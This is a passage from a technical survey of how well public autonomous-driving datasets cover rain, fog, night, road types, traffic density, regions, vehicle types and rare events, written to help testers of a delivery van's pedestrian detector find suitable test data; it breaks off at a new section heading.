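Many surveys only mark which conditions a dataset contains. *Data and Knowledge for Overtaking Scenarios in Autonomous Driving* (2023), for example, ticks rain for both nuScenes and Waymo Open in its table, although the share of rain in nuScenes is about thirty times as large. The same table ticks dawn for nuScenes, but Caesar and colleagues give no amount. Their night share of 11.6% and the day share of 88.4% in *DriveDiTFit* add up to 100%, so the dawn and dusk frames must be counted as either day or night.

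Ticks are still useful for seeing which conditions are rare across many datasets. Zhang and colleagues cover 32 datasets, some synthetic. Of these, 24 have a tick for rain, 23 for night, 18 for snow, 11 for fog and only three for strong light. Their survey is about bad weather, so it probably favours datasets that include it, and the proportions among all driving datasets are likely to be lower. BDD100K is one of the 11 datasets with a tick for fog.

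The surveys sometimes contradict one another or themselves. Caesar and colleagues list no rain for ApolloScape, a Chinese dataset, but Zhang and colleagues tick rain for it. Zhang and colleagues also mention direct sunlight when they describe Oxford RobotCar, a collection of repeated drives through Oxford, but leave its strong-light column empty. Testers should look at the data when a survey ticks a condition, and should treat a missing tick as only weak evidence that the condition is absent.

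*All You Need for Object Detection* (Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) has one of the few dataset comparisons with separate columns for glare and wet roads, as well as night, rain, fog and snow. Publishers usually document night and rain, but seldom glare, wet roads, fog or snow.

### Rain at night

The shares in the table don't show how often conditions occur together. Multiplying the share of rain by the share of night gives the share of rain at night only if the two are independent.

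BDD100K's tags can be used to check how well the separate shares of rainy and night images predict the number of rainy night images. In the training set, 5,070 of the 69,863 images are tagged "rainy" (7.26%) and 27,971 are tagged "night" (40.04%). Multiplying these shares gives 2.91%, or about 2,030 rainy night images. The actual number is 2,208, which is 9% more than the estimate. In the validation set, the estimate is 290 and the actual number is 286.

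The estimate is good for rain but poor for clear weather. About 53% of the training images are tagged "clear", so multiplying that share by the number of night images gives about 14,950 clear night images, but there are 22,884. Only 72 night images are tagged "overcast" and 49 "partly cloudy", probably because clouds hardly show against a dark sky and the annotators called most dry nights clear. The "clear" images therefore cover a different mix of weather by day and by night, which matters to a tester who uses them as the baseline for measuring the effect of rain.

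Small datasets can have much worse gaps because they depend on only a few drives. *DRIVE-C* (2026) describes a dataset of driving clips with artificial image damage, based on ten recorded scenarios. Three of the ten are at night, but all three are in cities under cloudy skies, so the dataset has no clear nights and no night driving on rural roads or freeways. All three are also in the test part, so the development part has no night clips for tuning a system.

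If a publisher reports the shares of two conditions only separately, the share of frames with both can be no larger than the smaller of the two and no smaller than their sum minus 100%. In nuScenes, 19.4% of annotated frames have rain and 11.6% were recorded at night, so between 0% and 11.6% show rain at night, or up to 4,640 frames. Multiplying the two shares gives 2.25%, or 900 frames, but 100 frames would be just as consistent with them. Waymo Open has about five rainy training scenes, so at most about five can show rain at night, and multiplication gives half a scene.

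Zenseact's shares of rainy frames and night frames would give roughly 3,000 rainy night frames. A tester can count them exactly with a short script, because Alibeigi and colleagues publish the weather, position, time and height of the sun for every frame.

*Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* requires at least 200 images in each group of test images and, for pedestrian tests, at least 500 people. In BDD100K's validation set, rain at night (286 images) and snow at night (273) would meet the image minimum. Fog at night would not, with seven images there and only 67 in the training set. The 286 rainy images may not contain 500 people, since fewer people walk about on wet nights.

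Some researchers make up for the shortage by adding rain to dry images. *Rethinking Nighttime Image Deraining via Learnable Color Space Transformation* (2025) presents 11,200 pairs of night images, made by adding streaks and drops to rain-free night images from BDD100K, and only 512 real images. Scarcity is only part of the reason for this, because the pairs are for training software to remove rain from pictures. That training needs the same scene with and without rain, and no camera can record both at once. The 512 real images are more useful for testing a detector, provided someone annotates the pedestrians in them. A*3D, a Singapore dataset of 39,000 annotated frames, also includes rain at night, according to Zhang and colleagues.

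### Datasets recorded in bad conditions

Several groups have recorded datasets specifically in bad weather. Most of these are smaller than the general datasets, but they contain much more of the conditions that the general ones lack.

Seeing Through Fog, the northern European dataset that Yoo and colleagues used to test image tagging, is the most relevant to the van. Zhang and colleagues list it as DENSE and mark it as covering rain, fog, snow and night. The recording car carried a lidar, a stereo camera, a far-infrared camera that picks up body heat, a weather station, and a gated camera. A gated camera flashes light and opens its shutter only when the light returns from a chosen distance, which keeps out most of the light that nearby fog reflects. Yoo and colleagues drew 100 night frames of light fog and 100 of dense fog from the dataset, so it has at least 200 foggy night frames, compared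 with 74 in all of BDD100K's training and validation images. The van's testers could use only the recordings from sensors like the van's own, because a good result with a far-infrared camera, for example, would tell them little if the van doesn't have one.

Unlike a naturally collected dataset, ACDC (the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences) has almost equal numbers of images for each condition: 1,000 foggy, 1,006 nighttime, 1,000 rainy and 1,000 snowy, according to *SUSTechGAN* (2024). The images come from a single camera, and annotators labelled each pixel with a class such as road or person. These labels suit tests of segmentation, the task of predicting the class of every pixel. Counting missed pedestrians also requires telling apart two people standing side by side, so it is worth checking that the download includes boxes or separate outlines for each person. Each group covers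 a single condition, and there is no group for rain at night.

CADC, the Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions dataset, covers winter driving in the Region of Waterloo in Ontario. The car that recorded it had eight cameras, a lidar and satellite positioning, and the team annotated about 7,000 frames. Zhang and colleagues describe it as the first driving dataset to focus on snow. Because the van is not designed to drive in snow, the dataset could only test whether the van notices snowfall and stops.

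For Boreas, a car repeated the same route in Toronto over the seasons, covering more than 350 kilometres in total. It carried a lidar, a camera and a 360-degree radar, and drove in conditions including rain, snow and darkness. Ithaca365 covers a 15-kilometre route driven repeatedly over a year and a half, in clear, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather, by day and at night. Tu and colleagues note that Ithaca365 spreads its data evenly across these conditions but is smaller than the general datasets.

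Repeated routes make it easier to isolate the effect of weather. If a detector does worse on rainy images than on dry ones in BDD100K, the rain may be responsible, or the rainy images may come from busier streets. On a repeated route, the buildings, lamps and road markings stay the same, so most of the difference comes from the weather and that day's traffic. However, good results on 15 kilometres of road may not carry over to other places.

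Synthetic datasets contain much more fog data. *FogDrive* has 666 simulated scenes with 132,996 frames. Half of the scenes (333) are at night, and each camera view comes in one clear version and three foggy ones. But 21% of the frames contain no annotated vehicle, and the published object counts cover only cars and trucks. The dataset can therefore test how well a vehicle detector performs as fog thickens, but it does not help test the van's detection of pedestrians.

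### Flooded roads

Until recently, public driving datasets almost entirely lacked flooded roads. In *FRED*, Malone, Demmel and Glaser (2026) compare existing datasets and find no water hazards in any of the well-known general ones, including KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo Open. They also mention several reported cases of self-driving vehicles failing to get through flood water safely.

The dataset covers five locations around Brisbane, recorded mostly after a major flood in early 2025. Three had serious flooding, one had puddles and one had a running stream. A person drove the research car as close to the water as was safe. The dataset has about 5,340 samples, or roughly nine minutes of driving at about ten samples a second. Each sample has front and rear camera images, a lidar scan and a precise position.

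Annotators marked the water, the road and everything else in the front-camera images of the flooded sequences. They used software to copy labels from one frame to the next, then checked and corrected the results by hand. Malone and colleagues did not label the lidar scans separately, because laser beams often fail to return from water, which leaves a hole in the scan where the water is. Users can instead project the lidar points into the labelled images.

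The team also drove through the same places again months later, when they were dry. Testers can therefore check for false alarms as well as misses, which matters because a car that brakes for every dark patch of asphalt is also dangerous. But the dataset is small and covers only one region, which limits what the results can show. A detector that has learned the colour of muddy Queensland flood water may not recognise a clear puddle in Hamburg.

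Two older datasets, Puddle-1000 and Night-Puddle, contain only camera images of standing water. Puddle-1000, which had 985 images, is no longer available because the storage service that hosted it closed, and Night-Puddle is hard to download outside China. As a result, hardly any data on flooded roads at night can be obtained.

### Why the gaps arise

Datasets mostly contain the weather of the places where their makers work. Of Waymo Open's 1,000 training and validation scenes, 379 come from Phoenix, a desert city, and the rest from San Francisco and Mountain View, where it almost never snows. About 45% of the annotated frames in nuScenes come from Singapore, which is rainy and has no winter. The CADC team worked in Waterloo, which gets plenty of snow. Zhang and colleagues describe a roadside lidar project in Nevada that collected data in rain, snow and wind but not in fog, which may be rare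 there.

The time of recording matters just as much, and publishers can choose it. Caesar and colleagues planned drives to vary place, time and weather, then hand-picked 1,000 interesting scenes from 15 hours of driving, some of them for their weather and light. This is probably one reason nuScenes has so much more rain than Waymo Open, though Singapore's climate must have helped.

A company fleet that records whatever it encounters collects mainly dry, daytime footage. *ZYT-World* (2026), a system that generates driving video for simulation, was trained on such fleet recordings. Its developers discarded many of the common clips and kept the rare ones. Even then, rain, fog and snow together made up only about 6.3% of the clips, and day clips outnumbered night clips by about two to one.

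A sharpness filter then removed about 2% of the clips because of a dirty lens or heavy rain or snow. This makes sense for training a video generator, because blurred clips teach it to produce blurred video. But it removes some of the most valuable clips for a safety test, since the van's detector will have to work with a camera covered in spray. Many datasets are checked for quality before release, so their rain may be lighter on average than the rain where the cars drove.

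The vehicles and sensors also work poorly in bad weather. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2021 that self-driving cars hardly operated in heavy rain or snow. A driverless shuttle at the University of Michigan stopped running whenever its windscreen wipers had to work continuously, and an automated minibus in Estonia failed to charge overnight in the winter cold. A person can drive a recording car in such weather, as the Brisbane team did, but it is dangerous, and a company that uses its test fleet for recording gets little data from days when the fleet doesn't run. Teams also can't choose the weather, and Zhang and colleagues point out that natural showers may be too short for collecting test data.

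Annotation is the third reason. Caesar and colleagues describe multi-sensor datasets as expensive to collect and annotate because the sensors are hard to combine, synchronise and calibrate. With a limited budget, each labelled frame needs to be useful, and two hours of dense fog may contain few visible objects. Teams that needed rare weather often had to find and label the images themselves. For *SUSTechGAN*, researchers took rainy driving images from YouTube videos and drew boxes around the pedestrians, cars and trucks. *Multi-label Scene Classification for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) used images from several public datasets and YouTube, but foggy scenes were still so rare that the researchers generated artificial ones.

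Bad weather can also make annotations incomplete. In nuScenes, annotators marked an object if at least one lidar or radar point fell on it. This rule is reasonable in clear weather, but rain and fog reduce the number of lidar points, so a distant pedestrian who would otherwise be labelled may go unlabelled. As with the unlabelled distant vehicles in *FogDrive*, a detector is then not penalized for missing the pedestrian, and a correct detection counts as a false alarm. The effect is probably small in light rain, and radar points make up for some of the loss, but the missing labels would make bad weather look less harmful than it is.

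### What the weather labels leave out

Even in datasets with plenty of rain, the labels rarely record how hard it was raining. Each BDD100K image has one label for weather, one for time of day and one for type of scene, so a drizzle and a cloudburst are both labelled "rainy". Liu and colleagues call for data that cover more types and intensities of weather. WaymoQA separates light rain from heavy rain. Light rain makes up 5.6% of its pairs, but heavy rain is too rare to appear among its main groups.

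Authors who do use levels may define them differently. Zhang and colleagues count rain as light below 4 millimetres an hour and as heavy only above 25, whereas the US threshold for heavy rain is about 7.6. Rain of 10 millimetres an hour is heavy under the US definition but between light and heavy under Zhang's. The van's ODD has to set a limit in millimetres an hour, so a label of "rainy" or "heavy rain" is not enough to decide whether a frame lies inside it.

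Fog labels have the same weakness. A tester would like to know the visibility in metres, because a pedestrian 60 metres away may be easy to see when visibility is 400 metres and invisible when it is 50 metres. Seeing Through Fog at least separates light fog from dense fog. Zhang and colleagues use the term fog when visibility is below 500 metres, and mist or dense smoke when it is below 100 metres.

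Synthetic fog is more exact. Foggy Cityscapes adds artificial fog to the daytime images of Cityscapes at three strengths, which *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) gives as attenuation coefficients of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre. The coefficient measures how quickly light fades on its way to the camera. Visibility is usually defined as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, which is about 3 divided by the coefficient, so the three strengths correspond to about 600, 300 and 150 metres. By Zhang and colleagues' limits, the weakest does not count as fog and none is close to the densest class, so good results on all three don't show how a detector performs in very thick fog.

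Datasets also define night differently. *BATON* (2026) describes a dataset about how control passes between drivers and driver-assistance systems, which has no weather labels. For part of the data, the team calculated local solar time and counted 7 pm to 7 am as night, which made up 58% of the hours and would include a bright June evening. *CROWD* is labelled by hand, but only as day or night, so each dusk recording has to go into one of the two groups. *BDD100K* (2018) reports roughly equal numbers of day and night videos, but its image labels are 52.6% day and 40.0% night because dawn and dusk have their own tag.

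Some weather labels are wrong. *Object Detection Under Rainy Conditions for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) shows BDD100K images tagged "rainy" that were taken in clear or cloudy weather. For their rain test, the researchers picked the truly rainy images by hand. An unknown number of the 286 rainy night images in the validation set may also be dry, so a tester who relies on them should check them by hand, which takes less than an hour.

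Datasets usually have no label for wet roads or glare, although both can occur without rain. If a road is still wet from an earlier shower, its weather label may well be "clear". Zenseact's annotators did mark whether the road surface was wet or covered with snow. Its list of frame data has no label for glare, but it does publish the sun's height and the car's heading, so a tester can pick out clear frames with a low sun straight ahead. Haeri Boroujeni and colleagues describe Adver-City, a simulated dataset of about 24,000 frames with rain, fog and glare in 110 scenarios. Its designers used American crash data to choose the places, such as junctions and rural bends.

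## Road type, traffic density and driving situations in existing datasets

Most public driving datasets show city streets. Motorways are fairly common too, but rural roads, roundabouts and roadworks are scarce, and hardly any publishers label traffic density. The delivery van's grid has four road types and three levels of traffic, so its testers have to work out the road type and traffic level for each dataset, partly from maps and partly by counting road users.

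### Streets, motorways and rural roads

Some roads are much harder to drive than others. *Is it Safe to Drive?* (Guo, Kurup and Shah, 2018) rates intersections as harder than straight motorways, and roundabouts as harder still, because a car has little time to yield and merge. Guo, Kurup and Shah also found that almost all research on intersections and roundabouts dealt with cities, and that the effect of rural roads on automated driving was poorly understood.

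The datasets are also mostly urban. *A Comprehensive Review on Traffic Datasets and Simulators for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sarker, Maples and colleagues, 2024) lists the setting of 17 datasets. Fourteen include urban scenes, six include highways and six include rural areas or countryside. The six rural entries overstate the supply of rural driving data, because VEDAI consists of aerial photographs and SemanticKITTI adds labels to KITTI's recordings. Surveys disagree about settings, as they do about weather. Sarker and colleagues call nuScenes "urban, rural", whereas *Towards Safer Cities* calls it urban.

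BDD100K, the large American dashcam collection, is more useful here because every annotated image has a scene label. Counting the labels in its files gives these amounts:

| Scene label | Training images | Share of training images | Validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| City street | 43,516 | 62.3% | 6,112 |
| Highway | 17,379 | 24.9% | 2,499 |
| Residential | 8,074 | 11.6% | 1,253 |
| Parking lot | 377 | 0.5% | 49 |
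| Undefined | 361 | 0.5% | 53 |
| Tunnel | 129 | 0.2% | 27 |
| Gas station | 27 | 0.04% | 7 |

*BDD100K* has no label for rural roads. *Dynamic loss balancing and sequential enhancement for road-safety assessment* (2022) lists "countryside" as one of the seven classes, but *Enhanced free space detection in multiple lanes based on single CNN* (2019) lists "undefined" instead, which matches the dataset's files. Country roads are probably scattered among the other labels, especially "highway", which in American usage can mean a two-lane road through fields. The dataset includes GPS positions for its videos, so a tester can re-sort the images using OpenStreetMap.

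Few images remain when road type is combined with weather and time of day. BDD100K's validation set has 286 images tagged as rainy and taken at night. If residential streets make up the same share of these as of the whole validation set (12.5%), about 36 show a residential street. The true number could differ a good deal, but a tester can count it from the labels. Either way, it is far too few to estimate a separate miss rate, even before splitting the images by traffic density.

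Some datasets deliberately cover only one type of road. comma2k19 has 33.65 hours of road-facing video in one-minute segments, all from Interstate 280 between San Jose and San Francisco. It suits a test of lane keeping on a motorway, but its thousands of clips show the same lane markings and barriers repeatedly. *CROWD*, the worldwide dashcam collection, leaves out rural roads and most motorways, and includes big urban roads only where the surroundings still look like a city. Its 36,204 hours of video are labelled by hand for day or night and for the type of recording vehicle, but no label separates main roads from residential streets.

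Some smaller datasets include country roads. The overview of driving datasets in *CROWD* includes DR(eye)VE, which has 74 five-minute drives through towns, countryside and motorways, and IDD-X, which has 85 hours of urban, rural and motorway driving around Hyderabad in India. For the van, the European recordings in Zenseact are the more obvious source, because the data file for each frame includes the road type.

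*DrivIng* (Rößle, Xie and colleagues, 2026) covers one route of about 18 kilometres through urban, suburban and motorway sections, driven once by day, once at dusk and once at night. The three drives lasted between 33 and 39 minutes, and people annotated all 63,000 frames. As with other repeated routes, a tester can compare a detector's night and day scores on the same motorway. However, each combination of light and road comes from a single drive, so one unusual drive could distort the comparison.

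### Junctions, roundabouts, ramps and roadworks

Publishers seldom label roundabouts or motorway ramps, so a tester usually has to look for them on a map. OpenStreetMap has a tag for roundabouts and separate road classes for motorway ramps, so one query along the recorded route finds both.

Even a famous dataset can contain few examples of a road type. *Towards Safer Cities* found four roundabouts in nuScenes, three in Boston and one in Singapore. Traffic in Singapore goes round clockwise, so only the three in Boston are of the kind that a van would meet in mainland Europe. The same study searched the area around Darmstadt for other features that are difficult for large vehicles. It found 49 tram crossings and a number of junctions where both streets are only about 2.5 metres wide, roughly the width of a lorry. There are probably more of these junctions, because the search could include only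 streets whose width a volunteer had entered.

Some publishers remove the positions that such a search needs. NVIDIA records the car's movement in each clip relative to its starting point, and the only location it gives is the country. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) converted the coordinates in their Chinese dataset, *OmniHD-Scenes*, to a local system for security reasons.

Maps do not help with finding roadworks, so recording teams have to capture them by luck, according to *Towards Safer Cities*. The dedicated dataset is ROADWork, from Carnegie Mellon University, which contains images of work zones in American cities with labels for cones, barriers, workers and so on. It may transfer imperfectly to Europe, where roadwork signs have different colours and shapes. The *DrivIng* route also passed several construction zones, and most of the 1,094 objects in its "other" class are barriers,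 cones and similar items. This suggests that testers can easily find most of the roadworks in any dataset that annotates cones, such as nuScenes, by sorting its frames by the number of cones.

### Trajectory datasets and the weather drones fly in

Roads that are rare in sensor datasets are often well covered by trajectory datasets, because a drone can hover over one roundabout for hours. These are the best-known ones:

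| Dataset | Places | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| highD | six motorway sections near Cologne | 16.5 hours, about 110,000 vehicles |
| inD | four German intersections | about 10 hours, over 11,500 road users |
| rounD | three German roundabouts | over 6 hours, 13,746 road users |
| openDD | seven roundabouts | over 62 hours, 84,774 road users |
| INTERACTION | roundabouts, junctions and merges in several countries | varies by place |

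rounD recorded up to 2,300 road users an hour, and openDD about 1,400. A tester who wants busy roundabouts may therefore prefer rounD, although openDD has ten times as many hours of recordings and covers more than twice as many locations.

Drone recording restricts the conditions a dataset covers. The highD team flew only in sunny, windless weather between 8 am and 5 pm to get clear images. Other teams with ordinary cameras face the same physical limits, because the camera needs light, wind moves the drone, and rain gets on the lens. Batteries also keep the flights short, and openDD's 62 hours took 501 flights of about seven and a half minutes each. Unless a publisher's flight records show otherwise, a tester should assume that a drone dataset contains only dry daytime traffic.

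Weather matters when testing a component that predicts how other road users will move. Drivers tend to slow down and leave longer gaps in rain, and pedestrians may hurry across the road. A predictor that does well on highD has been tested in only one kind of weather. Such a test doesn't depend on the images, so it is easy to forget that the weather still affected the recorded paths.

Trajectories from cars and roadside sensors have no such limit. nuPlan, a dataset for testing planners, contains about 1,200 hours from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore, according to *ReDrive*. Sensor datasets that follow each object from frame to frame can also serve as trajectory datasets. *DrivIng*, for example, includes a night drive, and about a third of the annotated clips in *OmniHD-Scenes* were filmed in rain. But a car's sensors record only the road users around it and lose those who pass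 behind a van, whereas a drone records everyone in the frame.

### Measuring traffic density

A few datasets label traffic density directly. NVIDIA's NuRec collection now has more than 1,500 three-dimensional reconstructions of 20-second drives that a simulator can replay. NVIDIA (2025) labels most of these scenes with a layout, such as ramp, roundabout or construction zone, and a density of low, medium or high. The description gives no thresholds, so "medium" could mean ten vehicles or thirty. FM3m, a set of 6,413 images of Croatian roads, has only a yes-or-no label for traffic. Its split is also unreliable because consecutive frames can appear in both the training and test sets.

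The description of NVIDIA's main driving dataset mentions four levels of traffic, from none to heavy, and four road types, but the file for selecting clips lists only the country, month, hour and type of recording vehicle. *DriveWAM* (2026), a paper on a driving model, filled this gap by using a vision-language model to tag road type, traffic density, weather and various events from 20 frames of each of 306,152 clips. Such tags need the same manual checks as weather tags.

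Where road users are annotated, counting is more dependable. The simplest measure is:

objects per frame = annotated objects ÷ annotated frames

For *OmniHD-Scenes* this is 514,619 ÷ 11,921, or about 43. Traffic engineers use a different measure:

density = vehicles ÷ (kilometres of road × number of lanes)

If there are 24 vehicles on 400 metres of a three-lane carriageway, the density is 24 ÷ (0.4 × 3), or 20 vehicles per kilometre per lane. The American *Highway Capacity Manual*, the standard reference for such calculations, gives about 28 passenger cars per kilometre per lane as the density at which motorway traffic breaks down, so traffic at 20 is heavy but still flowing.

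Density can also be roughly estimated from published totals by dividing the number of vehicles passing per hour by their speed. highD recorded 110,000 vehicles in 16.5 hours, or about 6,700 an hour in both directions. If they averaged 100 km/h, there were about 67 vehicles on each kilometre of road. With four to six lanes, that is 11 to 17 vehicles per kilometre per lane, so traffic was moderate on average. The dataset may still contain jams that do not show up in the average.

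Vehicles per kilometre per lane works well on motorways, where the road is simple and everyone on it is in a vehicle. On a shopping street it leaves out the pedestrians, who are the point of the van's test. Objects per frame includes them, but its published values are hard to compare:

| Dataset | Objects per frame | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|
| *OmniHD-Scenes* | 43 | cars, large vehicles, riders and pedestrians, up to 70 m ahead and behind and 55 m to each side |
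| nuScenes | about 35 | 23 classes, including barriers and cones, on all sides |
| *DrivIng*, day | 20.6 | 12 classes, including barriers and cones, on all sides |
| *DrivIng*, dusk | 15.0 | the same |
| *DrivIng*, night | 12.8 | the same |
| METEOR | about 6.5 | road users seen by a forward camera |

METEOR has the lowest figure in the table, although it was recorded in India to capture dense traffic. Its forward-facing camera covers only part of the scene, while the roof-mounted lidar on a nuScenes car covers all directions. Annotation rules also differ. Liu and colleagues plotted where the annotated objects lie around the car in six datasets and found that the range and density differed in each. A tester who relied on the table alone might reject METEOR despite its crowded streets.

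Traffic density can be compared across datasets by counting the same classes within the same distance, such as road users within 50 metres. In *DrivIng*, about 60% of the annotated objects are that close, so the daytime average falls from 20.6 objects to about 12. Parked cars should be counted separately, because a quiet residential street may have forty of them and no traffic. They still matter for testing a pedestrian detector, because people step out from between them. Where the annotations track objects over time, the tester can identify parked cars as those that never move.

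Counts also fail in the densest traffic. When the recording car is stuck between two lorries, they block its view, and the annotators may mark little else. The car's speed helps identify these cases, since 10 km/h on a motorway almost always means a jam. Most datasets include the car's movement, and NVIDIA's does so for every clip. Speed is a poorer guide on city streets, because cars also slow down for red lights.

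Published averages are worth checking. Rößle and colleagues report an average of 20.6 objects per frame for their daytime drive, but their total of about 560,000 objects in 23,092 frames gives 24. The dusk and night totals also give slightly higher averages than reported. The differences may come from rounding or filtering, and they don't change the order of the three drives.

The night drive has roughly 40% fewer objects per frame than the day drive on the same route, which the paper attributes to people's daily habits. This makes the effect of darkness harder to measure, because a detector might do better at night than it would on a crowded dark street, where more people block one another from view. All three drives include many frames with more than 50 objects, so the tester can compare busy frames across drives. This is better than using a single average density, and it fits the van's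 grid, which requires the number of frames in each of the sparse, moderate and dense bins.

### Datasets with dense or mixed traffic

Several teams deliberately chose crowded roads. ApolloScape, a Chinese dataset from Baidu, divides its street scenes into easy, moderate and heavy according to the number of movable objects in view. Few publishers sort their scenes by traffic density themselves. Because these categories depend on the number of objects in the image, they cannot be applied to a dataset with a different camera angle.

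METEOR contains more than 1,000 one-minute videos from India, in which cars, motorcycles, rickshaws and pedestrians share the road with little regard for lanes. The mix of road users matters as much as their number, because a detector trained in Europe has seen few three-wheeled rickshaws, and a planner trained there has learned from traffic that mostly keeps to its lanes. When Yoo and colleagues ran Alpamayo 1.5, a recent end-to-end driving model, on METEOR and Seeing Through Fog, the model misread traffic lights and misjudged which road users to give way to. They showed examples but did not measure how often these errors occurred.

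Most of the public-road data in *OmniHD-Scenes* come from a test zone for automated vehicles in the Chinese city of Changsha. Urban streets and overpasses dominate, and drivers change lanes and brake sharply around the recording car. The dataset has 1,501 clips of 30 seconds, but only 200 of them, about 1.7 hours, have bounding boxes so far. The team picked those clips to cover different kinds of scene, so their average of 43 objects per frame is not a measure of ordinary traffic in Changsha.

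How much this helps the van depends on what it will meet on the road. If its city has no rickshaws, METEOR can still show how the detector copes with crowds and blocked views, but missed rickshaws should not count against the detector. Datasets from European city centres are closer to what the van needs. EuroCity Persons, a pedestrian detection dataset, covers 31 cities in 12 European countries, according to *CROWD*.

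### Countries

Yoo and colleagues count real-world datasets from nearly 50 countries on all inhabited continents, up from a handful of countries in 2019, but the datasets are unevenly spread. Of the 191 datasets in Liu and colleagues' survey for which *Towards Safer Cities* cites locations, 48 come from Europe, half of them from Germany, and 40 come from the United States. Having a dataset also does not mean that a country's roads are well covered, since many of the datasets each come from one university and one city.

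NVIDIA's Physical AI Autonomous Vehicles dataset has the widest reach of any with cameras and lidar in every clip. Its 1,727 hours are about 310 times as much as nuScenes has. The November 2025 version had 310,895 clips of 20 seconds, though later papers report 306,152. Half of the clips come from the United States and 15% from Germany. The van's testers would look first at Sweden, Finland, Denmark, Estonia, Lithuania and Latvia, which together have 27,175 clips, or 151 hours. The month and hour of each clip give a fair idea of the light.

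But the published files don't state how many of those 151 hours show rural roads or heavy traffic. *Towards Safer Cities* lists the dataset's scope as "urban", although NVIDIA says it includes highways and rural roads. Finding the van's cells would mean tagging the clips and then annotating the pedestrians. For a company that can afford it, this may still be cheaper than sending out a recording car for several winters.

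*CROWD* reaches even further, with footage from 10,538 towns and cities in 238 countries and territories, but a map of these places would hide how unevenly the footage is spread. The 1% of localities with the most footage (106 of them) account for 69% of the hours, and New York alone accounts for 6%. More than half of the localities have only one segment each. The collection includes 59 African countries and territories, but they account for only 3% of the hours. For a test in a particular city, the number of hours recorded there matters more than the dataset's geographic reach.

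### Trucks, buses and trams

Nearly all sensor datasets come from cars. The first public one from a truck was TruckScenes, released by the truck maker MAN, with 747 scenes from Bavaria. Most show motorway driving between freight depots, and a few show cities and terminals. TruckDrive followed in 2026 with 3,828 scenes from American highways. It uses longer-range sensors because a loaded truck needs more distance to stop.

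Neither dataset has much of the driving that is hardest for trucks, such as tight turns in old town centres. *Towards Safer Cities* also found that perception datasets largely lack bridges and underpasses with height limits. Its research team has begun recording such places around Darmstadt.

The van falls between the two kinds of vehicle. If its camera is mounted above the windscreen, at two and a half metres, it has a view down over parked cars and can capture the heads of people behind them, which a car's camera may miss. Scores on nuScenes might then slightly understate the detector's performance on the van in crowded streets, unless the change in height makes the detector worse. Only data recorded at the van's camera height can show which effect is larger.

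*Towards Safer Cities* found no large public dataset for city buses. Tram data are limited. RailSem19 has 8,500 still images from trains and trams, with labels for each pixel, and a newer dataset has recordings from one camera and one lidar on a tram in Asia. *CROWD* includes video that its curators labelled as coming from buses, trucks and bicycles, but a detector generated its bounding boxes, so they cannot serve as the correct answers in a test.

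### Rare situations

Ordinary recordings contain few dangerous moments, such as a child running into the road, so some publishers have searched large archives of recorded driving for them. The situations in Waymo's WOD-E2E make up less than 0.03% of daily driving. Matching its 12 hours would take more than 40,000 hours of ordinary recording. KITScenes LongTail, from the Karlsruhe group that also made KITScenes Multimodal, contains multi-camera video of rare events, the path driven, and experts' written explanations of what the driver should do. Both datasets are meant for end-to-end systems, and their labels are better suited to testing the path a system chooses than to counting the pedestrians it misses.

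NVIDIA's *CASCADE* annotates a small part of the large NVIDIA dataset. People first picked about 2,000 eventful clips, in which the car had to react to someone or drove through an unusual place such as a construction zone. A classifier trained on these selected about 30,000 candidates from the full set, and annotators described 2,066 of them (11.5 hours). For each clip they recorded who did what and why, for example that the car braked because of a pedestrian. One person annotated each clip and a second reviewed it.

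*CASCADE* labels only the road users that mattered to the event, so a tester can use it to measure how many important pedestrians a detector misses, but not how many false alarms it raises. Labels for road type, weather and similar conditions are optional. A clip without the label "roundabout" may still show one, so the tester should record the presence of a roundabout as unknown.

nuPlan sorts its drives into more than 30 types of situation, including lane changes, turns across oncoming traffic and encounters with pedestrians. Only 120 of its 1,200 hours come with camera and lidar recordings, and software produced the three-dimensional annotations. If a detector and that software both overlook the same person in a dark doorway, the test will not record a miss. The van's team would need to have people correct the boxes in the frames it uses.

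*DriveWAM* shows that rare events remain scarce even after a search of the whole NVIDIA dataset. It built a test set of 1,000 clips and took up to 30 for each tag that appeared in under 1% of the test clips. These rare tags include accident scenes, animals on the road, police officers directing traffic and pedestrians emerging from behind an obstacle. A model assigns the tags, and as with the snow tags, the false ones can outnumber the true ones. If one clip in 1,000 shows an animal on the road, and the model wrongly tags 1% of the others as showing one, about ten of every eleven animal tags will be wrong.

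Simulation can supply any number of the missing situations. *Cosmos 3* (2026), a paper from NVIDIA, describes SDG-DriveSim, a set of synthetic videos. Its makers describe a scenario in words, such as an approaching ambulance or a pedestrian who crosses at an odd angle, and a simulator renders up to ten versions with different light, visibility, road surface and vehicles. Comparing the versions can show which change causes a detector to fail. But people have to think of each scenario first, so this method will not find situations that nobody expected.

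### Why crashes are missing

Crashes are the largest gap. They are so rare that even a very large dataset will probably contain none. American drivers have about 1.2 police-reported crashes per million kilometres. At an average of 50 km/h, the 1,727 hours of NVIDIA's dataset cover about 86,000 kilometres, over which an ordinary driver would average about 0.1 crashes. Most clips tagged "accident scene" probably show the aftermath of a crash that the recording car drove past.

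Collections of crash videos uploaded by dashcam owners are biased towards spectacular footage, because people seldom share near misses in which a driver braked in time. To avoid this bias and sample ordinary driving, *CROWD* excludes crashes, near misses and their aftermath. This suits research on everyday traffic, but it means that the largest collection of city video deliberately contains no dangerous moments.

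The best real-world evidence comes from studies that put cameras in volunteers' vehicles for months. The American 100-Car study logged over 47,000 hours and catalogued the crashes and near-crashes in them, and the European UDRIVE project collected more than 88,000 hours from cars, trucks and motorcycles. Privacy concerns make such video hard to share. For its crashes and near-crashes, the 100-Car study released measurements and annotations, which are enough to reconstruct a crash in a simulator but include no images for testing a detector.

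Staged tests are a partial substitute. Zheng and colleagues drove their sensor car towards dummy pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles on a closed track, in some runs with the view blocked until late. They set the time to collision (the distance to the dummy divided by the closing speed) to 3, 2 or 1.8 seconds. At 50 km/h, 1.8 seconds is 25 metres. The van's testers could use such clips to check how early the detector finds a person who suddenly appears, by day and at night. They would first have to check that the staged clips are among the 200 with annotations. A dummy on an otherwise empty track is also easier to find than a person on a crowded street, so a detector that misses the dummy has clearly failed, but finding it doesn't show that the detector would work on a crowded street.

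## How much test results change with the conditions

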